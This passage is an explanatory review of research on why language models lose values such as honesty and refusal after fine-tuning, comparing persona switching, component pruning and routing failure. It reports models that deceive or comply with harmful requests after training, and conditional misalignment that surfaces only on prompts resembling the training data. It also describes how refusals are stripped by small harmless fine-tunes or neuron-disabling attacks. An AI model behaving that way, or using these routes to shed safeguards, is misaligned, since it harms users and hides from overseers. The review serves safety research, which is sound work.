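# Component pruning versus persona switching as explanations of value loss after fine-tuning

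## The two explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to behave well as an assistant, and then they or their customers often train it again on narrower material, such as medical questions or computer code. Sometimes the model then behaves worse on prompts unrelated to the new data. It may lie more often, or give weapons instructions that it used to refuse. Researchers want to know what changed inside the model, partly because the answer could help predict which good behaviours will survive the next round of training.

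Component pruning is the explanation that fine-tuning removes or weakens the separate machinery behind particular values, especially values that the new data did not exercise, and leaves the rest alone. (This differs from weight pruning, in which engineers deliberately delete weights from a network.) Persona switching is the rival explanation that the model can already play many characters and fine-tuning makes it more likely to play a worse one, so many values change together. In both explanations, a "value" is a stable tendency of the model to act well or badly in one respect, such as honesty, whether or not the model cares about it.

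### Training, weights and activations

In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases the persona view on this stage. For example, a story might be about a man whose ex-colleague asks him for a recommendation for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, the model needs some working representation of the man's aims. Base models therefore learn a large number of characters, or personas. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character labelled "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training includes fine-tuning, but from here on "fine-tuning"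 means an additional round after post-training.

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that define it. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for each prompt. In Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the internal state after each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. We can treat each list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. An activation direction is a direction in that space along which some trait or concept varies.

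In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found such a direction by averaging the model's activations separately over safe and unsafe answers to the same medical questions, then subtracting one average from the other. When the contrast is between a model showing a character trait and the same model not showing it, the result is called a persona vector. Directions can also be found with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits internal states into many rarely active parts. The direction belonging to each part is called a sparse autoencoder feature. To test whether any such direction affects behaviour or merely accompanies it, researchers can add the direction to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering.

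Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a frozen 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses $W + BA$ instead (up to a scaling constant), where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. With $r = 32$, $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA can cancel a frozen weight's effect but cannot delete the weight, so component pruning under LoRA always means overriding the components behind a value. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly.

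### How researchers measure a value

Researchers measure a value by counting the answers that go against it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight bad behaviours, including deception and discrimination. The model writes ten answers to each open-ended prompt. Two other language models judge every answer from 0 to 100 on the behaviour, where 100 is fully aligned, and again on coherence. Answers that score 50 or less on coherence are excluded, because a garbled answer is poor evidence of the behaviour. The rate of bad behaviour is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 on the behaviour. Refusals of dangerous requests count as good answers. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, refusals are excluded because they give the judges nothing to compare with the reference answer.

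Because of the cut-offs, an answer whose score falls from 95 to 35 leaves the rate unchanged, while one whose score falls from 31 to 29 counts in full. Domingues and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of cut-offs, and no model moved more than one place in their ranking of eight. This supports comparisons between models more than it supports conclusions about small changes in a single value.

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so researchers also need a matched control, a second fine-tune on the same or similar prompts with good answers. Comparing the two fine-tunes isolates the effect of the bad answers. This is the standard way to establish emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

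### Two small models

Write $a_i$ for the rate at which a model acts well on value $i$ before fine-tuning, so that 0.93 for honesty means honest answers 93% of the time. Under component pruning, the rate after fine-tuning is

$$a_i' = a_i(1 - d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the fraction of that value lost. Each value has its own $d_i$, and in the pure version of the explanation one of them gives no information about another. EMERGE happens to report exactly this quantity. Domingues and colleagues divide the rise in the bad rate by one minus the original bad rate, and since the good rate is one minus the bad rate, the result is $d_i$. The unit favours neither explanation; anyone can compute $d_i$ whatever caused the loss.

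Some evidence supports separate machinery. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) traced safety in Llama 2 chat models to about 3% of the weights, and *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) tied fewer than 0.4% of a model's neurons to values. Training can damage such machinery through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when it trains on different data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that forgetting is mixed up with the misalignment that appears after fine-tuning.

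Small components are not necessarily separate, though. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how steering Llama-3-8B towards one of ten values affects the others. Steering towards achievement also raised power and stimulation, an effect the paper calls value leakage. Editing a sparse set of neurons instead of steering along a whole direction reduced the leakage, and what remained fell mostly on related values. A realistic version of component pruning should therefore allow for closely related values being lost together.

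Persona switching has a different form:

$$a_i = \sum_k p_k m_{ik}$$

Here $k$ runs over characters, $m_{ik}$ is the rate at which character $k$ acts well on value $i$, and $p_k$ is the weight of that character. The weights add up to one, and training changes only the weights. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) worked out the mathematics of this form in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They wrote a model's output distribution as a weighted sum of components, so the model's expected behaviour is the average of the components' expected behaviours, with the same weights. *PICLe* (2024) uses this decomposition with personas as the components.

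The mixture form alone is a weak hypothesis, because any distribution over text can be written as a mixture of something. The testable claim is that the characters exist before fine-tuning and stay the same while their weights change. On the first part, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a set of directions already present in the model before fine-tuning carries the later misalignment. The second part is disputed. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms that keep characters distinct, which would change the $m_{ik}$. The mixture account may also fit future assistants less well. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer essay, leaves open whether longer and more intensive post-training will make them less persona-like.

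An invented example with two characters shows how the formula behaves. One is a villain who lies readily and cares little about users but still refuses most requests for help with weapons. Fine-tuning raises the villain's weight from 0.02 to 0.30. Losses in the last column are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Value | Assistant | Villain | Rate at villain weight 0.02 | Rate at villain weight 0.30 | Loss |
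|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Refusing weapons help | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Care for users | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Honesty, for instance, starts at 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.93 and ends at 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.70, a loss more than twice as large as that of weapons refusal. A single change of weight produced all of these numbers, so uneven losses are not evidence against a persona switch. Component pruning would explain the same numbers by saying that training damaged honesty and mostly spared refusal.

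Two-character switching predicts that the ratios between losses on different values stay fixed. Each loss equals the change in the villain's weight (0.28 here) times the gap between the Assistant and the villain on that value. The gaps are 0.85 for honesty and 0.39 for weapons refusal, so the loss in honesty is always about 2.2 times the loss in weapons refusal, whether the villain's weight ends at 0.10 or at 0.60.

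Component pruning can fit the same table just as well, with $d_i$ of 0.26 for honesty, 0.11 for weapons refusal and 0.27 for care, so the behaviour of one fine-tuned model cannot distinguish the two explanations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) makes a similar point about a closely related pair of explanations, a drift back towards the unaligned base model and the strengthening of one particular direction. The geometry of the activations distinguishes those two, but behaviour does not. Behaviour becomes more informative with several fine-tunes. For example, if a second dataset lowered weapons refusal by 0.40 and left honesty unchanged, no shift between this Assistant and this villain could explain the result.

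A defender of persona switching could make the explanation fit the numbers again by adding a third character, a blunt and honest expert who complies with any request. Each extra character adds one free parameter, and with nine suitably different characters the formula can fit almost any modest pattern of change in eight values. Persona switching is therefore testable only if its defenders use few characters, or fix the $m_{ik}$ in advance by prompting the original model to play the villain and scoring its answers.

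"Fixed ratios" also seems slightly too strict for real data. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured how often the same trait appeared in other subjects. If the villain had the same weight in every subject, plotting the two rates against each other would give a straight line. They found straight lines only after a probit transform, which replaces each rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). When fine-tuning updated all layers, the line accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation in each of the 14 pairs of subjects they plotted.

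The simple mixture has the wrong shape, because a straight line in probit units is usually a curve in ordinary rates. It does correctly have a single variable, since how far training pushed the model largely determines both rates. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. These results compare one trait across subjects, so they don't show whether honesty and care for users depend on the same variable.

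### The participation ratio

With eight values and dozens of fine-tunes, nobody can check ratios by eye. Instead, one can put the losses in a table with a row for each fine-tune and a column for each value, and compute how the columns vary together (their covariance matrix). The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that matrix are the amounts of variation along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is the number of directions that effectively carry the variation:

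$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3, so three directions share the variation equally. Eigenvalues of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 9/7.86 ≈ 1.15, so nearly all the variation is along one direction.

The ratio does not have to be a whole number. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that it is exactly $n$ when $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and that shrinking one of those $n$ eigenvalues gives a value between $n-1$ and $n$. For the eight behaviours in EMERGE, a value near 1 would mean they move together, and a value near 8 would mean they move independently.

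Switching between two characters implies a ratio of exactly 1, apart from noise, and switching among $K$ characters implies a ratio of at most $K-1$. Component pruning implies a ratio near the number of values if the $d_i$ are unrelated and similarly variable. A low ratio is weaker evidence for switching than it looks, because fine-tunes vary in intensity. If more intensive fine-tunes damage every component more, pruned values also fall together.

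Researchers also apply the formula to different kinds of measurements. Costa and Vicente compute it from the model's activations as it responds to 1,000 prompts that each assign it a persona. They point out that shifting all the personas by the same amount, or rescaling them all, leaves the ratio unchanged. Their version can detect a shrinking range of characters but not a uniform shift of every character towards the villain.

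### Five contrasting predictions

The two explanations differ most directly on whether values fall together. Persona switching predicts that the ratios between losses in different values will stay stable from one fine-tune to the next, as long as the same two characters, the Assistant and a villain, are involved. It also predicts that the values on which the villain differs most from the Assistant should fall furthest. Pruning gives no reason to expect either result. Related values may still fall together under pruning if they share components, but then similarity of meaning should determine the grouping, and the villain's profile should be a poor guide to it.

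The explanations also differ on which features of the data cause the damage. Pruning, at least in the form that emphasises disuse, predicts that a value weakens when the training data never exercise it. For example, neither a dataset of medical questions with wrong answers nor a matched control with right ones contains requests for weapons help, so weapons refusal should decline about equally after training on either. Persona switching predicts that the damage depends on the content of the answers. Marks and colleagues propose asking of each training example what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is probably careless or malicious, and training shifts the Assistant in that direction. A sharper test would keep the bad answers but rewrite the prompts to ask for them openly. The data would exercise the same values as before but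 imply an obedient character instead of a malicious one, so only persona switching predicts a large difference between the two versions.

The speed of value loss is less decisive evidence. Suppose disuse shrinks a component by 0.1% at each training step. About 90% of it remains after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, with the fastest loss at the start. Now suppose that training works like updating on evidence, and that the villain is 1.5 times as likely as the Assistant to produce each bad example. Each example then multiplies the villain's odds by 1.5. Raising the villain's weight from 0.02 to 0.30 multiplies its odds by 21, which takes eight examples. The curve is S-shaped, with slow growth while the weight is tiny and faster growth afterward. Gradient descent doesn't update this neatly, so we shouldn't expect eight examples to be enough in practice. Pruning could also be fast if training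 actively shrank a component instead of just leaving it unused. A sudden collapse is therefore mainly evidence against slow decay through disuse, and only weak evidence for a new character.

If a persona switch caused the losses, the old values should return easily, because the model can still play the Assistant. They should also return together, which is the more telling prediction. In the example above, training on honest answers alone could move the villain's weight back to 0.02, and care for users would then recover without a single example about care. Under pruning, the same training would repair only honesty, and care would need its own data. Quick recovery of the retrained value is weak evidence for a switch by itself. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, which examined models on synthetic tasks, found that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities, and LoRA leaves every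 original weight in place, so many kinds of loss might be quick to undo. It is more informative to measure how far recovery spreads to values that the retraining did not target.

The last prediction is about cues in the prompt. In the mixture model, a prompt changes the characters' weights, just as training does. A prompt that is 21 times as likely in the villain's text as in the Assistant's raises the villain's weight from 0.02 to 0.30, the same change that fine-tuning made in the table. Wolf and colleagues prove a general version: under their assumptions, if a sufficiently distinct bad component has any weight at all, some prompt brings it out. Persona switching therefore allows for a model that passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this pattern after three common methods of preventing or repairing emergent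 misalignment. Pruning does not predict it, because a model that has lost the machinery behind honesty should show the loss on ordinary prompts too.

### Routing failure

A third explanation, routing failure, is that the model still represents a value but the representation no longer determines the output. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for refusals, which can collapse after as few as 100 harmless training examples. Routing failure produces the same pattern of rates as pruning, with a large $d_i$ for refusal and small ones elsewhere, so it also predicts that one value can fall while others hold. It does not require training data that imply a bad character.

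However, routing failure and persona switching both predict that refusal can be lost quickly and restored easily, so an experiment in which refusals vanish within minutes and come back after a few corrective examples cannot distinguish them. Measuring the model's other values can help. Under routing failure, honesty and care for users should hardly change when refusal collapses, and examples of refusal should restore only refusal. Routing failure also gives no reason to expect prompts that resemble the training data to bring out more bad behaviour than other prompts.

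Distinguishing routing failure from pruning requires examining the model's activations. If routing has failed, the activations should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the model stops refusing, whereas if training has removed the components that make this distinction, the activations should no longer show it.

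## How training could remove a single value

Component pruning assumes that a model's values rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. The best-known source for this idea is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Rewarding experiences build up these influences, called "shards". For example, when a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this produces something like a friendship shard.

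Supporters of shard theory apply it to AI with varying confidence. The overview *Shard Theory* says the theory makes predictions about both humans and AI models trained with rewards. A later post, *shard theory is it true for humans*, says only that the theory might also apply to AI. AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI will pursue one coherent goal or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

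The claim that a value fades when training stops exercising it appears in none of these sources, and no one seems to defend it outright. It is better treated as a guess that seems natural under the component view. Shard theory may even imply the opposite, because if training strengthens or weakens whichever influences were active, a shard that the new data never activate should stay as it was.

### Weight decay

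The most literal form of disuse is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step to stop weights from growing too large. If a weight $w$ receives no other update, then after $T$ steps it equals

$$w_T = w_0(1 - \eta\delta)^T \approx w_0 e^{-\eta\delta T}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and $\delta$ is the decay setting.

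A fairly long fine-tune of 10,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, gives an exponent of 0.001, so 99.9% of the weight remains. At that rate, halving the weight would take about seven million steps. A run closer to pre-training, with 100,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, gives an exponent of 3, so only about 5% remains. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero during that run, as it often does, the exponent halves and about 22% remains.

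Weight decay could erase an unused component in a very long run, but it is far too slow to explain most losses after fine-tuning. Some models lose refusals within 100 steps, and even the stronger weight decay settings would leave 99.7% of an unused weight by then.

Weight decay also shrinks every weight by the same factor, so by itself it does not single out one value. Many networks rescale their activations between layers, which cancels much of the effect of this uniform shrinking. One value would fade only if training on the new data kept restoring the other weights but not the ones behind that value. This is hard to achieve in an ordinary network, where almost every prompt uses almost every weight.

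Under LoRA, weight decay has the opposite effect because it acts only on the added matrices $B$ and $A$. If each shrinks to 90% of its size, their product $BA$ shrinks to 81%, and the model moves back towards the original. Decay would therefore help restore an old value, so something else must be the cause when a model loses a value during LoRA fine-tuning.

### Interference

Training can also damage a value by overwriting weights that the value shares with the new task. Gradient descent changes weights to improve performance on the new data. If those data contain no harmful requests, the training objective doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at refusing them. Overwriting is the usual explanation of catastrophic forgetting. It differs from decay because active updates cause the damage, which can happen quickly.

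How much damage an update does depends on how much the old value needs the weights that changed. Fisher information measures that need. For a single weight $\theta_j$ it is

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt that calls for the value, $y$ is one of the model's own answers, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that answer. The number is large when a small change in the weight would greatly alter how likely the model is to give its usual answers. The full version is a matrix $F$, because some weights matter mainly in combination. Its eigenvectors are directions of weight change, and those with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions for that value.

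Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the matrix to estimate how much of a skill the model loses when its weights change by $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. Suppose one weight has a Fisher information of 100, another has 0.01, and they have no joint effect. Moving the first by 0.1 gives a $\Delta u$ of 0.5, which makes ideal answers roughly 40% less likely. Moving the second by the same amount gives a $\Delta u$ of 0.00005. The formula holds only for small changes and assumes that the original model already answers ideally, so any change can only make it worse.

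Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so its updates can't point in random directions. A random update would have an expected share $d/n$ of its squared length in $d$ sensitive directions, where $n$ is the number of weights. With 100 sensitive directions and three billion weights, that is one part in 30 million, which suggests that random updates would be safe. The simplest explanation for the weakened refusals is direct overlap, where training on the new task changes sensitive weights from the first step. The distance moved along the sensitive directions is then proportional to training time $t$, and the loss is proportional to $t^2$.

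### Curvature

Springer and colleagues are more interested in updates that start out harmless and later become harmful. They call the conditions for this the Alignment Instability Condition. It requires that a few directions hold nearly all of a skill's Fisher information, and that the first update lies almost entirely outside them. It also requires "curvature coupling", where the gradient turns towards these sensitive directions as the weights change.

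An invented example with two weights shows how an update can turn. Let $y$ be a weight that matters for refusals and $x$ one that does not, and let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 1)^2 - c\,xy$$

with both weights starting at zero and $c$ positive. The slope of the loss in $y$ is $-cx$, which is zero at the start, so the first update changes only $x$. Once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ also reduces the loss. Perhaps $x$ is skill at the format of maths answers and $y$ is readiness to answer instead of objecting, and readiness starts to pay off only after the model has learned the format. Early in training $x$ is about $t$, so $y$ is about $ct^2/2$. If refusals have Fisher information $F$ along $y$, the loss is about

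$$\tfrac{1}{2}F y^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}F c^2 t^4$$

With $F = 100$ and $c = 0.2$, the loss is 0.00005 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.0008 at $t = 0.2$. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, compared with 4 under direct overlap.

The general theorem has the same form. Under the condition, the loss early in training is at least proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest Fisher eigenvalue among the sensitive directions and $\gamma$ is the strength of the curvature coupling. A developer who checks only the first updates, or who projects them away from the sensitive directions once and never recalculates, could miss the problem. The law could also explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly, since a fourth-power curve stays almost flat before it climbs. It applies only to a short initial period, so it can't be used to predict where the damage stops.

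If the fourth-power term dominates, the theory predicts that the losses on two values both grow as $t^4$ during a training run, so the ratio between them stays fixed. Persona switching between two characters also predicts a fixed ratio, so checkpoints from a single run may not distinguish it from pruning. However, a second dataset would usually have different values of $\gamma$ for each skill, which would change the ratio.

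The paper's experiments support some of this argument. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found a few large eigenvalues, as the condition requires. Part of this result was guaranteed, because an estimate from 100 answers can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the true matrix is. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets that ranged from dialogue summaries to openly harmful answers. A judge model scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. When training updated all the weights, Llama's score rose from 1.11 to 1.77 after training on the summaries and to 3.65 after training on bad medical advice.

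Springer and colleagues tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions explains these differences by putting each model's total weight change into the quadratic formula above, without the factor of one half. When all weights were trainable, this overlap score was low for the harmless datasets and much higher for most of the damaging ones. The exception was a selected set of 100 harmless-looking instruction examples, which raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 without a clearly higher overlap score. With LoRA, overlap and harmfulness had no clear relationship. They suspect that LoRA creates new dominant directions, which the original model's Fisher matrix does not cover.

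These results are decent evidence that interference matters when all weights are trainable, but not for curvature specifically. Measuring $\gamma$ in models of this size would have taken too much compute, and the experiments did not track how the damage grew over time. The paper also says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on each of two harmless datasets, against 1.11 before. Either those runs did not meet the condition, or the damage was too small to detect.

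The theory is in one respect the closest thing to a formal version of component pruning. Springer and colleagues divide alignment into skills, such as refusal and factual accuracy, that can degrade independently, and give each its own sensitive directions. However, they estimated those directions only for safety. If honesty turned out to have nearly the same directions as safety, the theory would predict that honesty and refusal degrade together.

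### Whether values have separate parts

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* found that roughly 3% of weights matter for safety but much less for general ability. This figure is often cited as evidence of a separate safety component, but it excludes other weights that are important for both, so it covers only the separable part of what safety depends on. "Safety" here means refusing harmful instructions, which counts as a single value in this debate.

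If those weights contained the value, freezing them during later training should preserve it. The same paper tested this by fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Freezing worked only in the mildest case, with ten training examples and more than half of the weights frozen. With 50 or 100 examples, refusals mostly disappeared anyway. The paper suggests that training created new pathways around the frozen weights. As with LoRA, a component can stay unchanged while the behaviour it used to produce disappears.

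Other parts of the network can also come to support the same value. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) presents a defence called ABS-Align, which identifies the neurons that refusals depend on most. It gradually switches them off while training the model to prefer safe answers, so that other parts of the network have to take over. It then switches the original neurons back on, so that both they and the other parts support refusals.

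Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then tested the models against an attack that disables safety neurons, using a score from 0 for refusal to 1 for fully useful harmful answers. Under attack, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 before ABS-Align and 0.23 after it. The same safety training gave 0.52 with no neurons switched off and 0.50 with random neurons switched off, so the additional training accounted for only some of the improvement. The rest depended on disabling the particular neurons that refusals had relied on. This is good evidence that those neurons had a specific function, and also evidence that the location of a value is partly an accident of training.

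ABS-Align raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 9 to 14 points in all four models, although the training was about safety. Component pruning does not obviously predict this. Truthfulness and refusal could share a cause, but the paper does not report TruthfulQA scores for the two comparison runs, and the preference data may have rewarded accurate answers directly, so the reason for the increase is unclear. The experiments also do not show that the extra machinery would help refusals survive another round of fine-tuning. The attacks were on finished models, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude adversarial fine-tuning from what the defence covers.

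Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea of separate components more directly in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted the weights of base models from those of their aligned versions and extracted the main directions of the difference. Several proposed defences assume that safety is stored in these directions. If that were right, fine-tuning on harmful answers should affect these directions more than fine-tuning on maths problems does.

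In tests on five Llama and Qwen models, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the share of the update that fell along the supposed safety directions was about the same for harmful answers as for maths. These directions did have unusually large effects on behaviour. When the researchers kept only the part of a maths update that lay along them, maths accuracy improved more than when they kept an equally large part along random directions. Doing the same with a harmful update made the model more harmful. They also trained models on a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% maths. Removing the supposed safety directions from that update reduced harmfulness but also lowered maths accuracy. They conclude that models learn efficiently along these directions, whatever they are being trained to do.

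This conflicts less with the 3% result than it seems to. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the directions in which alignment training changed the weights most, which are not necessarily the directions with the highest Fisher information, so they could have missed a small, sensitive component. Their result still counts strongly against the idea that a developer can protect safety by isolating one simple region of weight space.

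However, neither paper compares one value with another. Both test whether safety is separate from general ability, while the component pruning explanation requires refusal to be separate from honesty or care for users. If refusal shares many weights with maths and few with honesty, maths training could damage refusal without affecting honesty, which is the pattern that pruning predicts.

### Sharing instead of disuse

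In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on maths problems with written reasoning and measured how often each model then complied with harmful requests. This training raised the rate by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on a comparison dataset, which had the same maths questions but only required the model to copy earlier text, changed the rate by just 0.05 points. Neither dataset exercised refusals, so disuse should have done about equal damage in both cases. The harm therefore came from something about learning to reason.

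Yan and colleagues think that safety and reasoning compete for the same neurons. They found neurons that were more active when a model refused a harmful request than when it answered a close paraphrase. Disabling these neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by 13 points on average, while disabling random neurons slightly lowered it. Disabling these neurons also reduced maths accuracy by 18 points, compared with 7 for random neurons. They therefore contributed to maths performance before any fine-tuning.

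To track the competition during training, they took the harmonic mean of two changes in the safety neurons: how much their activity shrinks on harmful requests and how much it grows on maths problems. This score is high only when both changes are large. Changes of 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4, while 0.75 and 0.05 give about 0.09, although both pairs have an ordinary average of 0.4.

Across checkpoints from maths training in four models, the correlation between this score and the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. The results varied widely between models. The correlation was only 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini, and in OLMo2-1B random neurons correlated almost as strongly as safety neurons (0.68 against 0.71). Successive checkpoints are also not independent, and any quantity that grows steadily during training will correlate with harm that grows steadily.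 The experiment that disabled neurons is stronger evidence of sharing than these correlations.

If Yan and colleagues are right, the component view needs a different account of which values are at risk. A value that stays completely inactive on the new data should be fairly safe, since training does little to change the components behind it. The vulnerable values are those whose components are reused for the new task, with nothing in training to test whether the old behaviour still works. This version of pruning predicts that values are lost when they share components with the task, so a list of the values that a dataset fails to mention would not be enough to identify those at risk.

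Another result is harder to explain by competition for neurons. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite the reasoning in a maths dataset in two ways. One version showed lazy habits, such as seeking easy confirmation of a first guess or only partly following instructions, and the other removed those habits. The lazy version weakened refusals more in seven of the eight models. In Qwen3-4B, harmful compliance rose by 22 points after the lazy version and fell by 6 after the careful one. Their neuron score also rose more after lazy reasoning, so the result is consistent with interference. But interference doesn't obviously explain why careless maths should use more of the neurons involved in refusal than careful maths does. Persona switching explains this more easily, because someone who cuts corners in a proof may also not stop to ask whether a request is dangerous.

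## Why harmless fine-tuning can stop refusals without erasing them

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful or careless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. In all the harmless fine-tunes, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

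Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, based on experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started from each model as released and from versions given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%.

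| Model | Extra safety examples | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

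Qwen lost most of its refusals and little else. Llama's other losses were larger. The version with 256 safety examples lost about a third of its margin over guessing on MMLU, so that model had a more general problem in addition to its refusal failure.

This is far too fast for disuse, since the whole run took only 25 updates of 20 examples each.

A few unusual examples in the harmless data that conflict with safety training don't fully explain the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training. It still complied with 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. When they ranked the examples a second way, it complied with 62% to 71%. Choosing examples that conflict less can reduce the loss of refusals, but it doesn't prevent it.

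### Refusal as a route to the output

Guo and colleagues think that a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and that safety training mostly teaches it to connect those representations to refusal. They call this connection "routing" and argue from four measurements that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it near the output.

They began with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in its weights. They calculated it for refusals and, as a comparison, for correct answers to science questions, using 100 prompts of each kind. The largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of the 64 largest was 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for science, so refusals depend more heavily on a single direction of weight change in each part of the network. In one of the last layers the gap was wider, at 0.718 against 0.223. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because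 refusals tend to use the same few phrases, and similar answers produce similar gradients.

The second measurement was sharpness, the size of the largest eigenvalue. Extra safety training had reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, it kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer. The corresponding rise for science answers was 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning made the route to refusal fragile.

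The sharpening could also be a result of the lost refusals. These Fisher estimates use fixed refusal texts, and the gradient for a text grows as it becomes less likely. For a single word with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that word's output score is $1 - p$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.50, and its square rises 2,500-fold. This effect less easily explains why the middle layers became flatter while the last ones sharpened.

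For the third measurement, they took the activations after each layer, at the point where the answer begins, and converted them into word scores as if no further layers remained. This technique is called the logit lens. They summarised the scores after layer $\ell$ as a margin:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in C} z_{\ell,t}$$

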